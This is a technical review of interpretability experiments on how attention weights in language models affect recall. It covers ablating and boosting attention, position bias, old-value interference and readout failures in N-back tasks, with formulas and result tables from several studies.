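If a model uses attention to retrieve each item, removing attention at one place in a list should mainly harm recall of the items there. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) tested this by training GPT-2 Small from scratch to repeat lists of 64 nouns in any order, then disrupting attention at various positions. Recall fell for the item at the disrupted position and its immediate neighbors, while the rest of the list was largely unaffected.

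The first token was the exception, because disrupting attention to it lowered recall across the whole list, including items the edit didn't target. Salvatore and colleagues take this as evidence that the attention sink helps the model retrieve from its entire context. The edit itself may also lower recall by distorting the other attention weights. For example, if a head has 0.97 of its attention on the sink, removing that weight and rescaling the rest to sum to one increases every other token's weight 33-fold.

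The effect varies by model and task. When Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the layers with strong sinks, models trained to recall only the last few items showed no significant change. Even when the task was to recall the full list, the effect was much weaker on Llama-3.2-1B than on GPT-2. In RecurrentGemma, recall improved when the Only edit removed any attention weight on the first token during generation.

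### Internal states the model never met in training

Every edit changes the residual stream, so all later layers work with vectors that differ from those of a normal run, and further edits in those layers add to the difference. An edit during reading also lasts longer than one during generation, because the model stores the altered key and value vectors and uses them for every token of the answer. With Binary during reading, for example, RecurrentGemma produced mostly nonsense. With Binary during generation alone, its sentences made sense but had little to do with the question. When asked for the best thing to do in San Francisco, it once replied, "The most important thing is to be kind."

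An edit can do this kind of damage without touching the target, as when Liu masked neutral filler. If accuracy falls after an edit, the model may lack the information it needs, or it may no longer work properly. Controls help to distinguish these explanations, such as editing random heads or other positions in the list, or testing the model's predictions of ordinary text. General damage is less likely to explain a rise in accuracy, so the corrected errors in Guo and colleagues' experiment are particularly useful evidence that some heads cause wrong answers by promoting rivals.

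## Adding attention to the target pair

Removing attention from the target often makes recall fail, but adding attention won't necessarily correct a wrong answer. The error may occur in a later step that the extra attention can't affect. To test this, researchers take prompts that a model gets wrong, increase its attention to the right item and check whether the answer changes.

Many of these experiments add a constant $\beta$, called a bias, to the target's attention scores. This multiplies the target's exponentials by $e^{\beta}$, and the softmax then rescales all the weights to sum to one:

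$$a^*_{\text{new}} = \frac{e^{\beta} a^*}{e^{\beta} a^* + (1 - a^*)}$$

A bias of 0.69 nearly doubles a small share of attention, and a bias of 4 raises the share from 0.05 to 0.74. Every other token loses the same fraction of its weight, whether it belongs to a rival, filler or the attention sink.

### Doubling attention in the middle of a list

Models often recall an item best near the start or end of the context, a pattern Liu and colleagues called "lost in the middle". Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, looked for its cause in the attention weights. They gave Mistral-7B a list of 50 pairs of random strings, moved the target pair through the list, and measured the average attention weight from the last token of the prompt to the pair's tokens.

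Shallow layers attended mostly to the start or end of the prompt, wherever the target was. In layers 15 to 20 of 32, attention followed the target, but less strongly when the target was in the middle of the list. Accuracy also dipped for targets in the middle, and the dip in attention grew with context length.

Yu and colleagues then doubled the attention weights on the 25th pair while the model was running, and accuracy rose when that pair was the target. They conclude that uneven attention causes much of the position effect. The experiment shows that attention affects recall at that position, but it covers only one position in one model. To show that attention accounts for most of the dip, they would have to equalize attention across the whole list and find that accuracy evened out.

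Another of their experiments comes closer to that. It blocked the target pair's tokens from attending to any earlier text except the first token, but only in layers 2 to 8, and did not directly change attention in layers 15 to 20. The aim was to make the target's vectors resemble those of the first pair in a list. Attention on the target in the later layers rose at every position, and for targets in the middle of the list it nearly reached the level for targets at the start. Accuracy also rose.

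However, the change also means that the value vectors of the target's tokens no longer contain anything copied from earlier pairs. This might help recall even if the attention weights stayed the same.

### Old values as rivals

In the prompts that Guo and colleagues use, the competing items are old values of the same variable. These values have an order, unlike the competing codes in the river task, so a careful reader can tell which value is current.

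In the simplest version, a list assigns one variable a series of values, each replacing the one before, among unrelated lines. Qwen2.5-7B made almost no errors when there were no old values. With two old values, its accuracy was 91% in 20-line lists and 70% in 80-line lists. With eight, it was 51% and 38%. Of its 333 errors, 331 were old values of the right variable. Larger models can handle more changes. With 64 old values in 320 lines, GPT-4o was wrong in seven of 50 trials, and each time it gave an old value.

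The main experiments use 1,200 dialogues in which a user states a preference about music, meals or learning and then changes it up to six times. Qwen2.5-7B gave the current value in 471 of them and an old value in 589. Not all of the 589 are clear mistakes. In half of the dialogues, the user later remarks that they are still thinking about an old value, and 507 of the old-value answers came from that half. The remark could mean that the user had returned to the earlier preference. When Guo and colleagues reworded the remark to make clear that the value was out of date, the rate of old-value answers in such dialogues fell from about 85% to 25.5%.

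To compare attention on the old and current values, they measured the old values' share of the two combined, at the position where the answer starts:

$$\rho_{\text{old}} = \frac{A_{\text{old}}}{A_{\text{old}} + A_{\text{current}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{old}}$ and $A_{\text{current}}$ are a head's attention masses on the old and current values. Averaged over all heads, this share was 19.4 percentage points higher when Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value than when it answered correctly. The largest differences were in the late layers. In Llama-3.1-8B the difference was only 1.2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The comparison adjusts for prompt length but not for the ambiguous remark, so part of Qwen's difference could reflect which dialogues it failed on.

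A shift in attention towards old values doesn't necessarily produce an error, either. Even when they answered correctly, five models attended more to the old value than in dialogues of the same length without a conflicting update.

The models rarely lost the current value altogether. Guo and colleagues trained a probe to identify it from the final layer's activations at the answer position, then tested the probe on dialogues it had not seen. When the models gave an old value, the probe still assigned the current one an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen and 82.2% in Llama. Probes trained on shuffled labels reached 3.2 to 6.4%. A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, but these results make it unlikely that the models failed because the current value had disappeared.

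### Tracing the error to the old values' key vectors

To find out which part of the computation favored the old value, Guo and colleagues took 120 lists that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong and made a twin of each that it got right. The twin has the same values in the same positions, but the earlier assignments belong to other variables, so nothing competes with the current value. They then copied one component at a time from the successful run into the failed one. If $g$ is the current value's score minus the old value's, the recovery is

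$$R = 100 \times \frac{g_{\text{after copying}} - g_{\text{failed}}}{g_{\text{successful}} - g_{\text{failed}}}$$

A recovery of 100% closes the gap between the two runs, and a negative one makes the old value even more likely.

| Component copied from the successful run | Mean recovery |
|---|---|
| Residual stream, early and middle layers | −0.5% |
| Residual stream, late layers | 78.1% |
| Key vectors of the old values | 49.2% |
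| Key vectors of the current value | −21.3% |
| Key vectors of all these values | 11.1% |
| Query vector at the last position | 11.2% |
| Output of late feed-forward blocks | 13.2% |

Replacing the late residual stream recovers the most, but by then it may already contain the answer. Replacing only the old values' key vectors is more informative, and it recovers about half of the gap. The new key vectors come from a list in which these values belong to other variables, so they should match the query less well and draw less attention.

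Copying the current value's key vectors had the opposite effect. In the failed run, these vectors may have encoded that the value was an update. The twin's vectors would lack that information, because the variable never has any other value there.

Measurements in the much smaller Pythia-160M help explain why adding attention might repair recall. One of its heads gave the current value 0.57 of its attention when the answer was correct and 0.08 when the model gave an old value. The current value's value vector favored the right token by similar margins, 0.20 when the model was right and 0.18 when it was wrong, so the head could still have passed on the right value if it had attended to it more.

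### Shifting attention to the current value

Guo and colleagues tested this idea in larger models. In selected heads, at the last position of the prompt, they added $\beta$ to the attention scores of the current value's tokens and subtracted it from those of the old values. This multiplies the ratio of current to old attention by $e^{2\beta}$. In five models they used an adaptive bias, which depends on how the head divides its attention to begin with:

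$$\beta = \min\left(8,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{m - \delta}{2}\right)\right), \qquad \delta = \log\frac{A_{\text{current}}}{A_{\text{old}}}$$

The constant $m$ sets the target ratio of attention on the current value to attention on the old ones. It was 4 in four of the models, which gives a ratio of about 55, and 2 in Mistral-7B, which gives about seven. If a head already exceeds the target ratio, the bias is zero.

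With $m = 4$, the formula gives these results for two invented heads:

| Head | Current value | Old values | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| First head, before | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| First head, after ($\beta$ = 2.55) | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Second head, before | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| Second head, after ($\beta$ = 2.35) | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.90 |

Both heads reach the desired ratio, but the second still gives the current value only a tenth of its attention. The method controls how much attention the target gets relative to its rivals, but *a\** can still vary.

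To choose the heads, Guo and colleagues calculated how much a slight shift in each one would raise the current value's score over the strongest old value. They did this on labelled dialogues that they kept out of the test, and selected 16 heads in Llama-3.1-8B and 32 in each of the other four models. The test used 960 further dialogues:

| Model | Unmodified accuracy | Attention shifted | Current value stated in the prompt | Change with random heads | Change with the shift reversed |
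|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.5% | 95.2% | 99.3% | −10.0 points | −16.4 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.7% | 93.1% | 68.9% | −5.1 points | −27.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7% | 88.6% | 65.4% | −2.5 points | −28.2 points |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4% | 81.4% | 98.4% | −0.5 points | −3.7 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.1% | 91.9% | 82.8% | −3.0 points | −27.7 points |

The gains range from 44.79 to 78.75 points, and at least 98% of the answers that were already correct stayed correct. Biasing random positions instead of the values changed average accuracy by less than 0.4 points.

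The control with random heads gave the more surprising result. It applied the same rule to the right tokens, in the same number of heads per layer, but lowered accuracy slightly on average, so more attention on the current value helped only in certain heads.

The method requires the location of the answer, which a rule-based program supplies by finding the latest update in the dialogue and marking the current and old values. That program could answer the question by itself, so Guo and colleagues also tried stating its answer in the prompt just before the question. This worked better than shifting attention in Qwen and Mistral but worse in both Llama models and Gemma. The experiment shows what extra attention can do once something else has located the target, but the method is not a usable remedy.

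The program also ignores, by design, remarks that the user is still considering an old value. In those dialogues, shifting attention may have replaced a defensible reading of the user's wishes. The results are therefore clearer evidence that attention controls which value the model gives than that shifting it corrects mistakes.

Correcting errors by shifting attention does not show that misplaced attention caused them. Llama-3.1-8B's share of attention on the old value was barely higher when it made errors, yet shifting attention corrected 395 of its 467 old-value answers. The average over all 1,024 heads may have hidden a larger difference in the 16 that mattered. Alternatively, something else may have caused the errors, and the extra attention may have outweighed it.

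### Why the same method failed in another model

Two other Qwen models received a fixed bias in eight heads. The bias raised accuracy from 37.60% to 68.85% in Qwen2.5-7B but only from 40.52% to 41.67% in Qwen2.5-14B, where it corrected 13 of the 491 answers that had given an old value.

The bias was 8 in the smaller model and 2 in the larger one. But a bias of 2 already multiplies the ratio of current to old attention by 55, so a weak bias is unlikely to be the explanation. The choice of heads is a more likely explanation. In the 14B model, Guo and colleagues picked the heads whose attention differed most between wrong and right answers. For the adaptive method, they picked heads by the effect a shift would have on the answer. A head can meet the first criterion without affecting the output, like head B in the toy model of a confounder. Eight heads may also have been too few.

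Earlier versions of the method also failed. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, shifting attention in selected heads worked no better than shifting it in random ones. The five large gains came from a version its designers had refined after such failures, though they tested it on new dialogues.

### Which heads and layers to boost

Zhu and colleagues varied the number of heads and the strength of the boost separately. Llama-3.2-3B had to answer a question from 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. The researchers marked that document and changed its share of a head's attention from $\pi$ to $\pi^{\tau}$, then scaled the other weights to keep the total at one. The document's share increases when $\tau$ is below one and decreases when $\tau$ is above one.

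When the answer was wrong, the average attention share was 0.106 for the relevant document and 0.202 for the strongest irrelevant one. In a head with these shares, setting $\tau = 0.6$ would change them to 0.26 and 0.17, which is enough to put the relevant document ahead. The stronger setting $\tau = 0.1$ would change them to 0.80 and 0.05.

Setting $\tau = 0.1$ in the 20 heads that attended most to relevant documents raised accuracy from 0.59 to 0.916. Almost eliminating attention to the relevant document in the same heads reduced accuracy to 0.320, close to the 0.276 that the model scored when the document was missing.

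The boosted model did better than the 0.847 it scored when the prompt contained only the relevant document, so extra attention evidently does more than remove competition from other documents. It may also make the model more likely to answer in the document's own words, which would help because the scoring requires one of a list of accepted answers.

The benefit shrank when Zhu and colleagues boosted more than 20 heads. With the strongest setting in 600 of the model's 672 heads, accuracy fell below the baseline. A head that normally gives the document 0.01 of its attention gives it 0.63 when $\tau = 0.1$, so hundreds of heads with other functions can no longer perform them. Boosting fewer than 20 random heads, with $\tau = 0.3$, improved accuracy by less than 0.3%.

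*Looking Is Not Picking* (2026) studies models that must pick the right tool from a list of descriptions in the prompt. It adds a bias of between −12 and +12 to the attention scores of one description. Across four models, raising the bias on the right tool's description from −12 to +12 increased the rate of correct choices from 0.19 to 0.97. The 0.19 is not the models' normal performance, because a bias of −12 suppresses attention to the right description. Boosting attention to a wrong tool's description instead reduced the average probability of the right tool to 0.02.

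In two of the models, the paper also applied a bias of 8 to a quarter of the layers at a time. Applying the bias to only the deepest quarter raised the success rate from 0.817 to 0.992, while applying it to all layers raised the rate only to 0.842. Applying it to either of the first two quarters roughly halved the probability of the right tool. The early layers presumably build the representations that later heads match and read, and forcing their attention onto one description could disrupt this.

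Part of the benefit may come from copying, since the boosted text includes the name of the tool that the model has to output. *Looking Is Not Picking* therefore also boosted the description without the name. The recovery rate was still 43.9%, but the damage rate, presumably the proportion of right choices turned into wrong ones, was 38.7%. In key-value recall, copying is the task, so this concern doesn't apply.

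The best layers for adding attention vary. Zhu and colleagues mostly boosted heads in layers 8 to 18 of 28, well before the deepest quarter.

An improvement can also be lost as the dialogue continues. In Pythia-160M, Guo and colleagues replaced the current value's key vector in one or more layers with the corresponding vector from a dialogue that the model got right. This corrected 92.8% of the errors when the question came straight after the update, but only 8.7% of the same errors when the rest of the dialogue, including another mention of the old value, came before the question. An early repair improves the match with the current value, but later text can still introduce a stronger match.

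### How much attention is enough

If recall depends on a threshold, the effect of boosting attention to the target depends on the share it already gets. Liu found a threshold of about 0.35 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Doubling a share of 0.20 would bring the target back above that threshold, doubling 0.05 would leave it far below, and doubling 0.45 would add little because recall already works. This prediction rests on a correlation, not on a test of such boosts, and the threshold differs between models.

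The adaptive bias is consistent with the idea that the threshold reflects the target's lead over its strongest rival, since the bias fixes the ratio between the current and old values regardless of the target's total share. But it both raises the current value and suppresses the old ones, so we can't tell from its success which change helps recall more. A simple experiment would settle this by moving attention from the rivals to the sink while keeping *a\** constant.

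### Boosts that don't know where the target is

A model in ordinary use has no label for the relevant item. Zhu and colleagues tried to work without this label by learning "focus directions", which are fixed vectors added to a head's query and key vectors. They trained these vectors to maximize attention on the relevant document, using prompts with no other documents. At test time, the prompts contain 20 documents, and a factor $\alpha$ controls how much of each vector to add.

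With the vectors in 20 heads, accuracy on the document task changed as follows:

| $\alpha$ | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 32.2% | 47.2% | 59.4% | 64.5% | 67.1% | 65.1% | 57.9% | 45.8% |

The best gain from the focus directions is about eight points, compared with more than 30 when the experimenters marked the document. Marking the document took attention away from all the others. The focus directions took it mainly from the attention sink and often increased attention to the irrelevant documents a little too, which probably explains the smaller gain.

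In one head, the relevant document's share of attention rose from about 0.21 without the vectors to 0.40 at $\alpha = 0.4$, while the strongest irrelevant document's share rose from about 0.16 to 0.21. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the shares were about 0.41 and 0.23, and accuracy started to fall. At $\alpha = 1$, the relevant document's share was down to 0.34, and the strongest irrelevant document's share was nearly as high.

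The effects were small on separate recall tests, which included the JSON task. Zhu and colleagues applied the vectors to 20 heads in five models, with $\alpha = 0.2$. All five models improved at 64,000 tokens, by 0.3 to 3.5 points, but at 32,000 tokens two improved and three got slightly worse. The largest effect they describe was on a needle test with several similar needles, where Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at 64,000 tokens rose from 48% to 63%.

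Yu and colleagues had more success by targeting the position effect. They found that some entries of the residual stream rise or fall steadily through a text, and so encode a token's position. In Mistral-7B, subtracting 0.3 from one such entry at a single pair's tokens raised attention to that pair above attention to the first pair in the list. Attention rose whether or not the chosen pair was the target.

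Their method therefore shrinks, removes or reverses one of these entries for every token, but only where the last position computes its attention in the middle layers. They chose the entry and the factor for each model on 100 recall examples. These are results for three of the eight models they tested, on lists of 140 pairs:

| Target's position in the list | Start | 25% | 50% | 75% | End | Average |
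|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-7B, unmodified | 98.6% | 67.0% | 62.4% | 83.4% | 100.0% | 82.3% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B, modified | 97.6% | 95.8% | 97.6% | 96.8% | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| MPT-30B, unmodified | 71.4% | 34.8% | 31.6% | 41.6% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
| MPT-30B, modified | 99.0% | 65.8% | 48.6% | 46.6% | 69.4% | 65.9% |
| Llama-2-13B, unmodified | 74.2% | 39.0% | 70.4% | 84.4% | 86.8% | 71.0% |
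| Llama-2-13B, modified | 41.2% | 17.0% | 49.6% | 76.8% | 84.8% | 53.9% |

Average accuracy rose in six of the eight models, stayed the same in Mistral-7B, which was already at 94.2%, and fell in Llama-2-13B. The method can help without knowing which pair is the target because it removes the advantage some pairs get from their position, so attention depends more on how well each pair matches the queried key. It would not help against a competing pair whose position is no better than the target's.

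### Sharper attention and attention to function words

Sharpening attention throughout the model is a cruder approach. Gao and colleagues divided the attention scores in Llama-3.1-8B by a temperature of 0.9, which increases every difference between scores by 11%. Accuracy on document questions fell at every proportion of hard distractors. They attribute the drop to the model having been trained with a temperature of one.

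The expected benefit was small in any case. In a 128,000-token context with 10% hard text, and with the margins used earlier (8.5 over easy text and 2.5 over hard text), a temperature of 0.9 would raise the target's share of attention from 0.10 to 0.13. The change also affects every head, including those not involved in the lookup. In heads where a distractor scores higher than the target, sharpening increases the distractor's lead.

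Dangal and Shakya added attention to something else entirely. Their bias applies to articles, a set of prepositions and punctuation marks, in every head and layer of four small models. The idea was that such function words might help to carry information across a sentence. A bias of 2 increased average attention on them by 16 to 24%, but predictions didn't improve consistently:

| Model | Effect of the bias |
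|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | Up to 2.8 points better at short distances, up to 1.5 points worse at longer ones |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Up to 5.0 points worse, in only two runs |

The increase in attention is oddly small. A bias of 2 multiplies a token's exponential in the softmax by 7.4, so attention within a single head would rise by only 20% if function words already had about 80% of it. The average may have included other tokens, or the bias may have had less effect than intended. Dangal and Shakya also checked the increase only at a distance of five tokens, although many of the predictions depended on text much further back.

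Even if this kind of bias worked perfectly, it would be a poor test of *a\**. In the river task, it would boost "the", "of" and the full stop equally in the target sentence and every rival sentence, while the digits of the code would lose attention. The experiment is evidence against boosting function words, but it has little bearing on whether boosting the target would work.

The claim by Dangal and Shakya that the decline in a model's attention doesn't predict its recall rests on a separate test, in which the model had to rank the name from one fact above the names from three others. Their figures for a distance of 80 tokens don't support it:

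| Model | Fall in average attention since distance 5 | Right name ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 10.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.7% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 84.0% |

Across the three models, recall is better where attention falls less. The difference between LLaMA and OPT is in the direction the decline in attention would predict, although Dangal and Shakya describe it as the opposite. These results are consistent with a relationship between attention and recall but can't establish one, because there are only three models and they also differ in size and design.

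Comparisons within a model fit less well with the idea that average attention determines recall. As the distance grew from 10 to 80 tokens, OPT's success rate rose from 36% to 84% while its average attention fell. But the facts were also further apart at the longer distances, which may have made them easier to distinguish. The average also covers whatever token is at a given distance, so it can fall steeply even if the few heads that look up the name still attend to it.

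## When the model attends to the right item and still answers wrongly

Increasing attention to the target can correct an answer if the model had attended to it too little. But attention only determines how much of each token's content a head passes on. The model can still go wrong in the readout, which is everything between attending to an item and producing the answer. An error is a selection failure if the heads that matter attended to the wrong item, and a readout failure if they attended to the right item and the model still answered wrongly.

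### What a head adds to an answer

A head's direct contribution to the logit of a token $y$ is a sum over the tokens that the head attends to:

$$\sum_{j \le n} a_j\, c_j(y), \qquad c_j(y) = (v_j W_O) \cdot u_y$$

Here $u_y$ is the unembedding vector for the answer $y$, and $c_j(y)$ is how strongly token $j$'s value vector, after the output projection, favors $y$. *a\** includes only the attention weights on the target.

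Suppose a head divides its attention the same way in two prompts about the river. The table shows how strongly each item's content favors 4821 over 7350, with each code treated as a single token.

| Item | Attention weight | Content, prompt A | Contribution, prompt A | Content, prompt B | Contribution, prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.60 | +10 | +6.0 | +2 | +1.2 |
| Rival | 0.15 | −10 | −1.5 | −10 | −1.5 |
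| Attention sink | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | +4.5 | | −0.3 |

The model answers 4821 in prompt A and 7350 in prompt B if nothing else in it favors either code, even though *a\** is 0.60 and the target has four times the rival's attention in both prompts. Earlier layers could have weakened the target's content in prompt B by mixing in material from neighboring sentences. The model could also answer prompt A wrongly if other heads and feed-forward blocks together favored 7350 by more than 4.5.

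*Contribution Weights* (2026) uses a related measure of how far each token pulls in the direction of the head's whole output. This measure can be negative, which allows for a head that attends to a token whose content works against the head's output. Wrong content can also do more harm than missing content. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026), giving distant tokens wrong value vectors raised the model's prediction loss by 2.0 nats, about seven times as much as deleting them.

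The formula for a head's contribution is an approximation. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) notes that the formula omits layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream. It also omits indirect effects, in which a later layer uses the head's output and changes the answer.

### Choosing heads by what they write

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) uses this sum to find heads that matter for retrieval. Its main test is NoLiMa, a benchmark in which the answer depends on the meaning of a hidden sentence and may share no words with it. In the paper's illustration, two heads attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the right answer is "Yuki". The first gives it 0.30 of its attention and adds almost nothing to the logit of "Yuki". The second gives it 0.08 but adds 1.3, so a score based on attention would wrongly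 choose the first.

Their score compares what a head adds from the target sentence with what it adds from an equal length of other text:

$$S_h = \sum_{j \in T} a_j\, c_j(y) - \frac{|T|}{n - |T|} \sum_{j \notin T} a_j\, c_j(y)$$

where $T$ is the set of target tokens, $n$ is the number of tokens in the context and $y$ is the correct answer token. Gema and colleagues average this over the correct tokens that the model writes.

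They then disabled the top heads by fixing each head's query vector at its average, so the head could no longer adapt its attention to the question. Disabling 50 heads in Qwen3-8B reduced the overlap between its answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to 0.000. The overlap fell only to 0.292 when they chose heads by Wu and colleagues' copy score, and disabling random heads made little difference.

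Only part of this advantage comes from measuring what heads write. A control version dropped $c_j(y)$ from the formula and used attention weights alone. Disabling its top 50 heads reduced the overlap to 0.148, about halfway between the other two results. The full score also did better than the control in Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-12B, and about equally well in two other models. The control did better in Gemma-3-27B, where disabling 20 heads reduced the overlap to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the full score.

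Removing heads that raise the correct answer's logit is bound to lower that logit, which could make the method circular. Gema and colleagues therefore also disabled heads that raise it mainly from text outside the target sentence. The models' answers barely changed, so the effect of disabling a head depends on which text its contribution comes from.

The advantage should be smaller for key-value recall. A head that copies 4821 has to attend to the digits it writes, so attention and contribution largely coincide. Disabling the same heads also hurt performance on ordinary needle tests in five of the six models, but less than on NoLiMa. The score uses only prompts that the model answers correctly, so it can identify heads worth examining but doesn't show whether they fail on the prompts that the model gets wrong.

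### Attention on the trials that go wrong

In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) measured attention during individual errors in 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The task is N-back, which psychologists use to test working memory. The model sees a series of letters and must decide whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. In 2-back, the last letter of "r t r" is a match, but the last letter of "r k t r" is not, because the first "r" is three places back instead of two. A matching letter at the wrong distance, like that first "r", is called a lure.

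N-back differs from key-value recall because the model has to find an item by its position, compare it with the current letter and give a yes-or-no answer. The contexts are also short, with three solved examples and a test series of 24 letters adding up to a few hundred tokens.

Gong measures performance by sensitivity, written *d′*, which compares how often the model reports a match when there is one (a hit) and when there isn't (a false alarm):

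$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A model whose hit rate equals its false-alarm rate has a *d′* of zero, however often it reports a match. With a hit rate of 0.81 and a false-alarm rate of 0.23, *d′* is 0.88 + 0.74 = 1.62.

The median *d′* across the models fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4. Lures caused many false matches in most models. At N = 2, the models reported a match for a median of 79% of the lures one place away from the target, compared with 4% of other non-matches.

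Such errors could arise because attention is too imprecise to single out the right position, or because content from other letters interferes with the decision even when attention lands on the right one. To distinguish these explanations, Gong took the five heads that most affected each model's answers and compared their attention on the target's line in the prompt with their attention on the lines before and after it. The heads count as locating the target if its line gets at least as much attention as either neighbor.

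| Type of trial | Heads locate the target |
|---|---|
| Match, answered correctly | 88–91% |
| Match, missed | 84–93% |
| Non-match, answered correctly | about 25% |
| Lure, wrongly reported as a match | 4–9% |

On missed matches, the heads attended elsewhere 7 to 16% of the time, hardly more than on matches the model caught. In 41 to 57% of misses, the heads located the target, but a classifier that Gong trained on correct trials classified their outputs as the wrong answer. In another 27 to 43%, it classified the outputs as the right answer, which later layers then lost. These percentages are medians across models for N = 2 to 4.

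In 91 to 96% of false alarms to lures, by contrast, a neighboring line received more attention than the target, and it was usually the line with the lure. Gong explains that these heads attend to the current letter wherever it appears. On this account, the error comes afterwards, when the model doesn't correct for the letter being at the wrong distance.

The models do seem to compute that distance. A probe trained on their activations could tell matches from lures almost perfectly at N = 2 and 3. It also correctly labeled 95% of the lures that the models had mistaken for matches at N = 2, and 86% at N = 3. The models' own preference for "match" over "no match" separated matches from lures only slightly better than chance.

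One weakness of the evidence about misses is that the model counts as having located the target whenever the target line gets more attention than each of its two neighbors. A line with 0.03 of the attention would count if its neighbors had 0.02 each, even though the other 0.93 went elsewhere.

The medians also hide exceptions among the larger models. In Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model in the study, the heads attended elsewhere on 68% of misses at N = 2 and 51% at N = 3. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was 45% at N = 3. In GPT-2 Large, which Gong left out of the medians because its top heads attended to none of the three lines, the shares were 72% and 54%. The selected heads may matter less in large models. Replacing the outputs of the top ten heads with their averages lowered *d′* by a median of 0.93 across all models, but by only 0.17 to 0.48 in Qwen2.5-14B.

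### Sharper attention or less interference

Gong next tested which kind of change improves performance:

| Change | Median effect on *d′* |
|---|---|
| Sharpen attention in the top three heads | +0.05 |
| Remove half of the letter content of every earlier item except the target | +0.60 |
| Remove half of a random component of the same size | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's letter content instead | −1.54 |

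Gong averaged the residual stream for each of the 20 letters in the task. The differences between these averages span 19 dimensions that encode which letter is at a position. Halving the distractors' components in those dimensions weakens the information about which letters they are but leaves the target and the position information intact. This raised *d′* in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N, including from 1.60 to 3.38 in Qwen2.5-14B at N = 3.

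A simple model explains why this could work. Let $S$ be the difference that the target's signal makes between matches and non-matches. Distractors add a bias $\beta$, which is negative if lures make non-matches look like matches, and random variation with standard deviation $\sigma_D$. The remaining noise has standard deviation $\sigma_z$. Removing a fraction $\alpha$ of the distractors' content gives

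$$d'(\alpha) = \frac{S + (1-\alpha)\beta}{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_z^2}}$$

With $S = 3$, $\beta = -1$ and both standard deviations equal to 1, removing half of the distractor content raises *d′* from 1.41 to 2.24 because it reduces both bias and noise. Sharpening one head removes only the distractor content that this head passes on. Under the model, removing all of the distractor content should work best, but in the experiment this raised *d′* by only 0.46.

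Gong concludes that the bottleneck is in the readout. But the experiments don't rule out a selection failure for lures. Sharpening increases the lead of whichever item is ahead, so we would expect a small average gain if the heads had selected the lure.

Removing letter content could also change what the heads select. Gong edits the residual stream at every layer, and the model computes both key and value vectors from it. A lure with half its letter content should match the current letter less well and draw less attention. Most of the improvement came from lure trials. The median false-alarm rate fell from 0.23 to 0.09, while the hit rate rose only from 0.81 to 0.83, so the edit did little for missed matches, which are the clearest cases of readout failure. (Gong recalibrated the threshold for reporting a match after each change, which affects how the gain divides between the two rates.)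 Measuring attention after the edit, or editing only the value vectors, would help separate the two explanations.

Gong's smallest models show most clearly that attending to the right item isn't always enough. Suppose a one-layer model attends equally to the current letter and the target, and its decision depends on a weighted sum of their contents. If the letters A and B contribute $s_A$ and $s_B$, the two possible matches give $2s_A$ and $2s_B$, and both non-matches give $s_A + s_B$. The matches also average $s_A + s_B$, so the model can't tell them from non-matches on average. When Gong fixed the attention of trained one-layer models on exactly these two positions, *d′* stayed within 0.07 of zero. A second layer can compare the letters after attention has brought them together, and models with a second layer and a suitable position code did well at every N.

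### Swapping weights and value vectors

An attention head's contribution is the product of weight and content, so an experimenter can swap either factor between two runs. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills*, did this using prompts with a set of instructions and a retrieved text. In one example, the instructions require vegan cooking and the text is a tiramisu recipe with eggs and mascarpone. They call it a procedural hallucination when the model follows the retrieved text instead of the instructions. Across nine models, 25.7% of answers were valid when the text conflicted with the instructions. When the text supported the instructions, 72.8 to 78.2% were valid, depending on whether it added new information or only restated them.

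To trace the difference, they ran each prompt with a supportive text and with a conflicting one. At an early step of the answer, they replaced the attention output in the conflicting run with a version built from the supportive run's weights, its value vectors or both. With $a', v'$ from the supportive run and $a, v$ from the conflicting one, the full change for each token is

$$a'v' - av = a(v' - v) + (a' - a)v + (a' - a)(v' - v)$$

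Swapping the value vectors alone gives the first term on the right, and swapping the weights alone gives the second. The last term appears only when both change, so the two separate effects needn't add up to 100%. The table shows how much of the full effect on the model's preference for a valid answer each swap recovered:

| Model | Value vectors swapped | Attention weights swapped |
|---|---|---|
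| Llama-3-8B | 68.3% | 15.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 67.7% | 12.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 64.8% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.6% | 8.5% |

When they limited the swap to the retrieved text, value vectors recovered 52.4 to 84.7% and weights 17.7 to 26.3%.

These results show that content made most of the difference between the two runs, but the texts also differed in content. For example, a rival sentence in one river prompt might say 7350, while the same sentence in the other prompt says 4821, the right code. Swapping the value vectors would then bring in the right code even if the model's original error was to attend to the rival. The different wording could also make the attention weights look less important, because weights from one text may fall on unrelated words in the other.

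Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing lists with the same values in the same positions. In that comparison, the old values' key vectors accounted for about half of the gap. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they varied different things.

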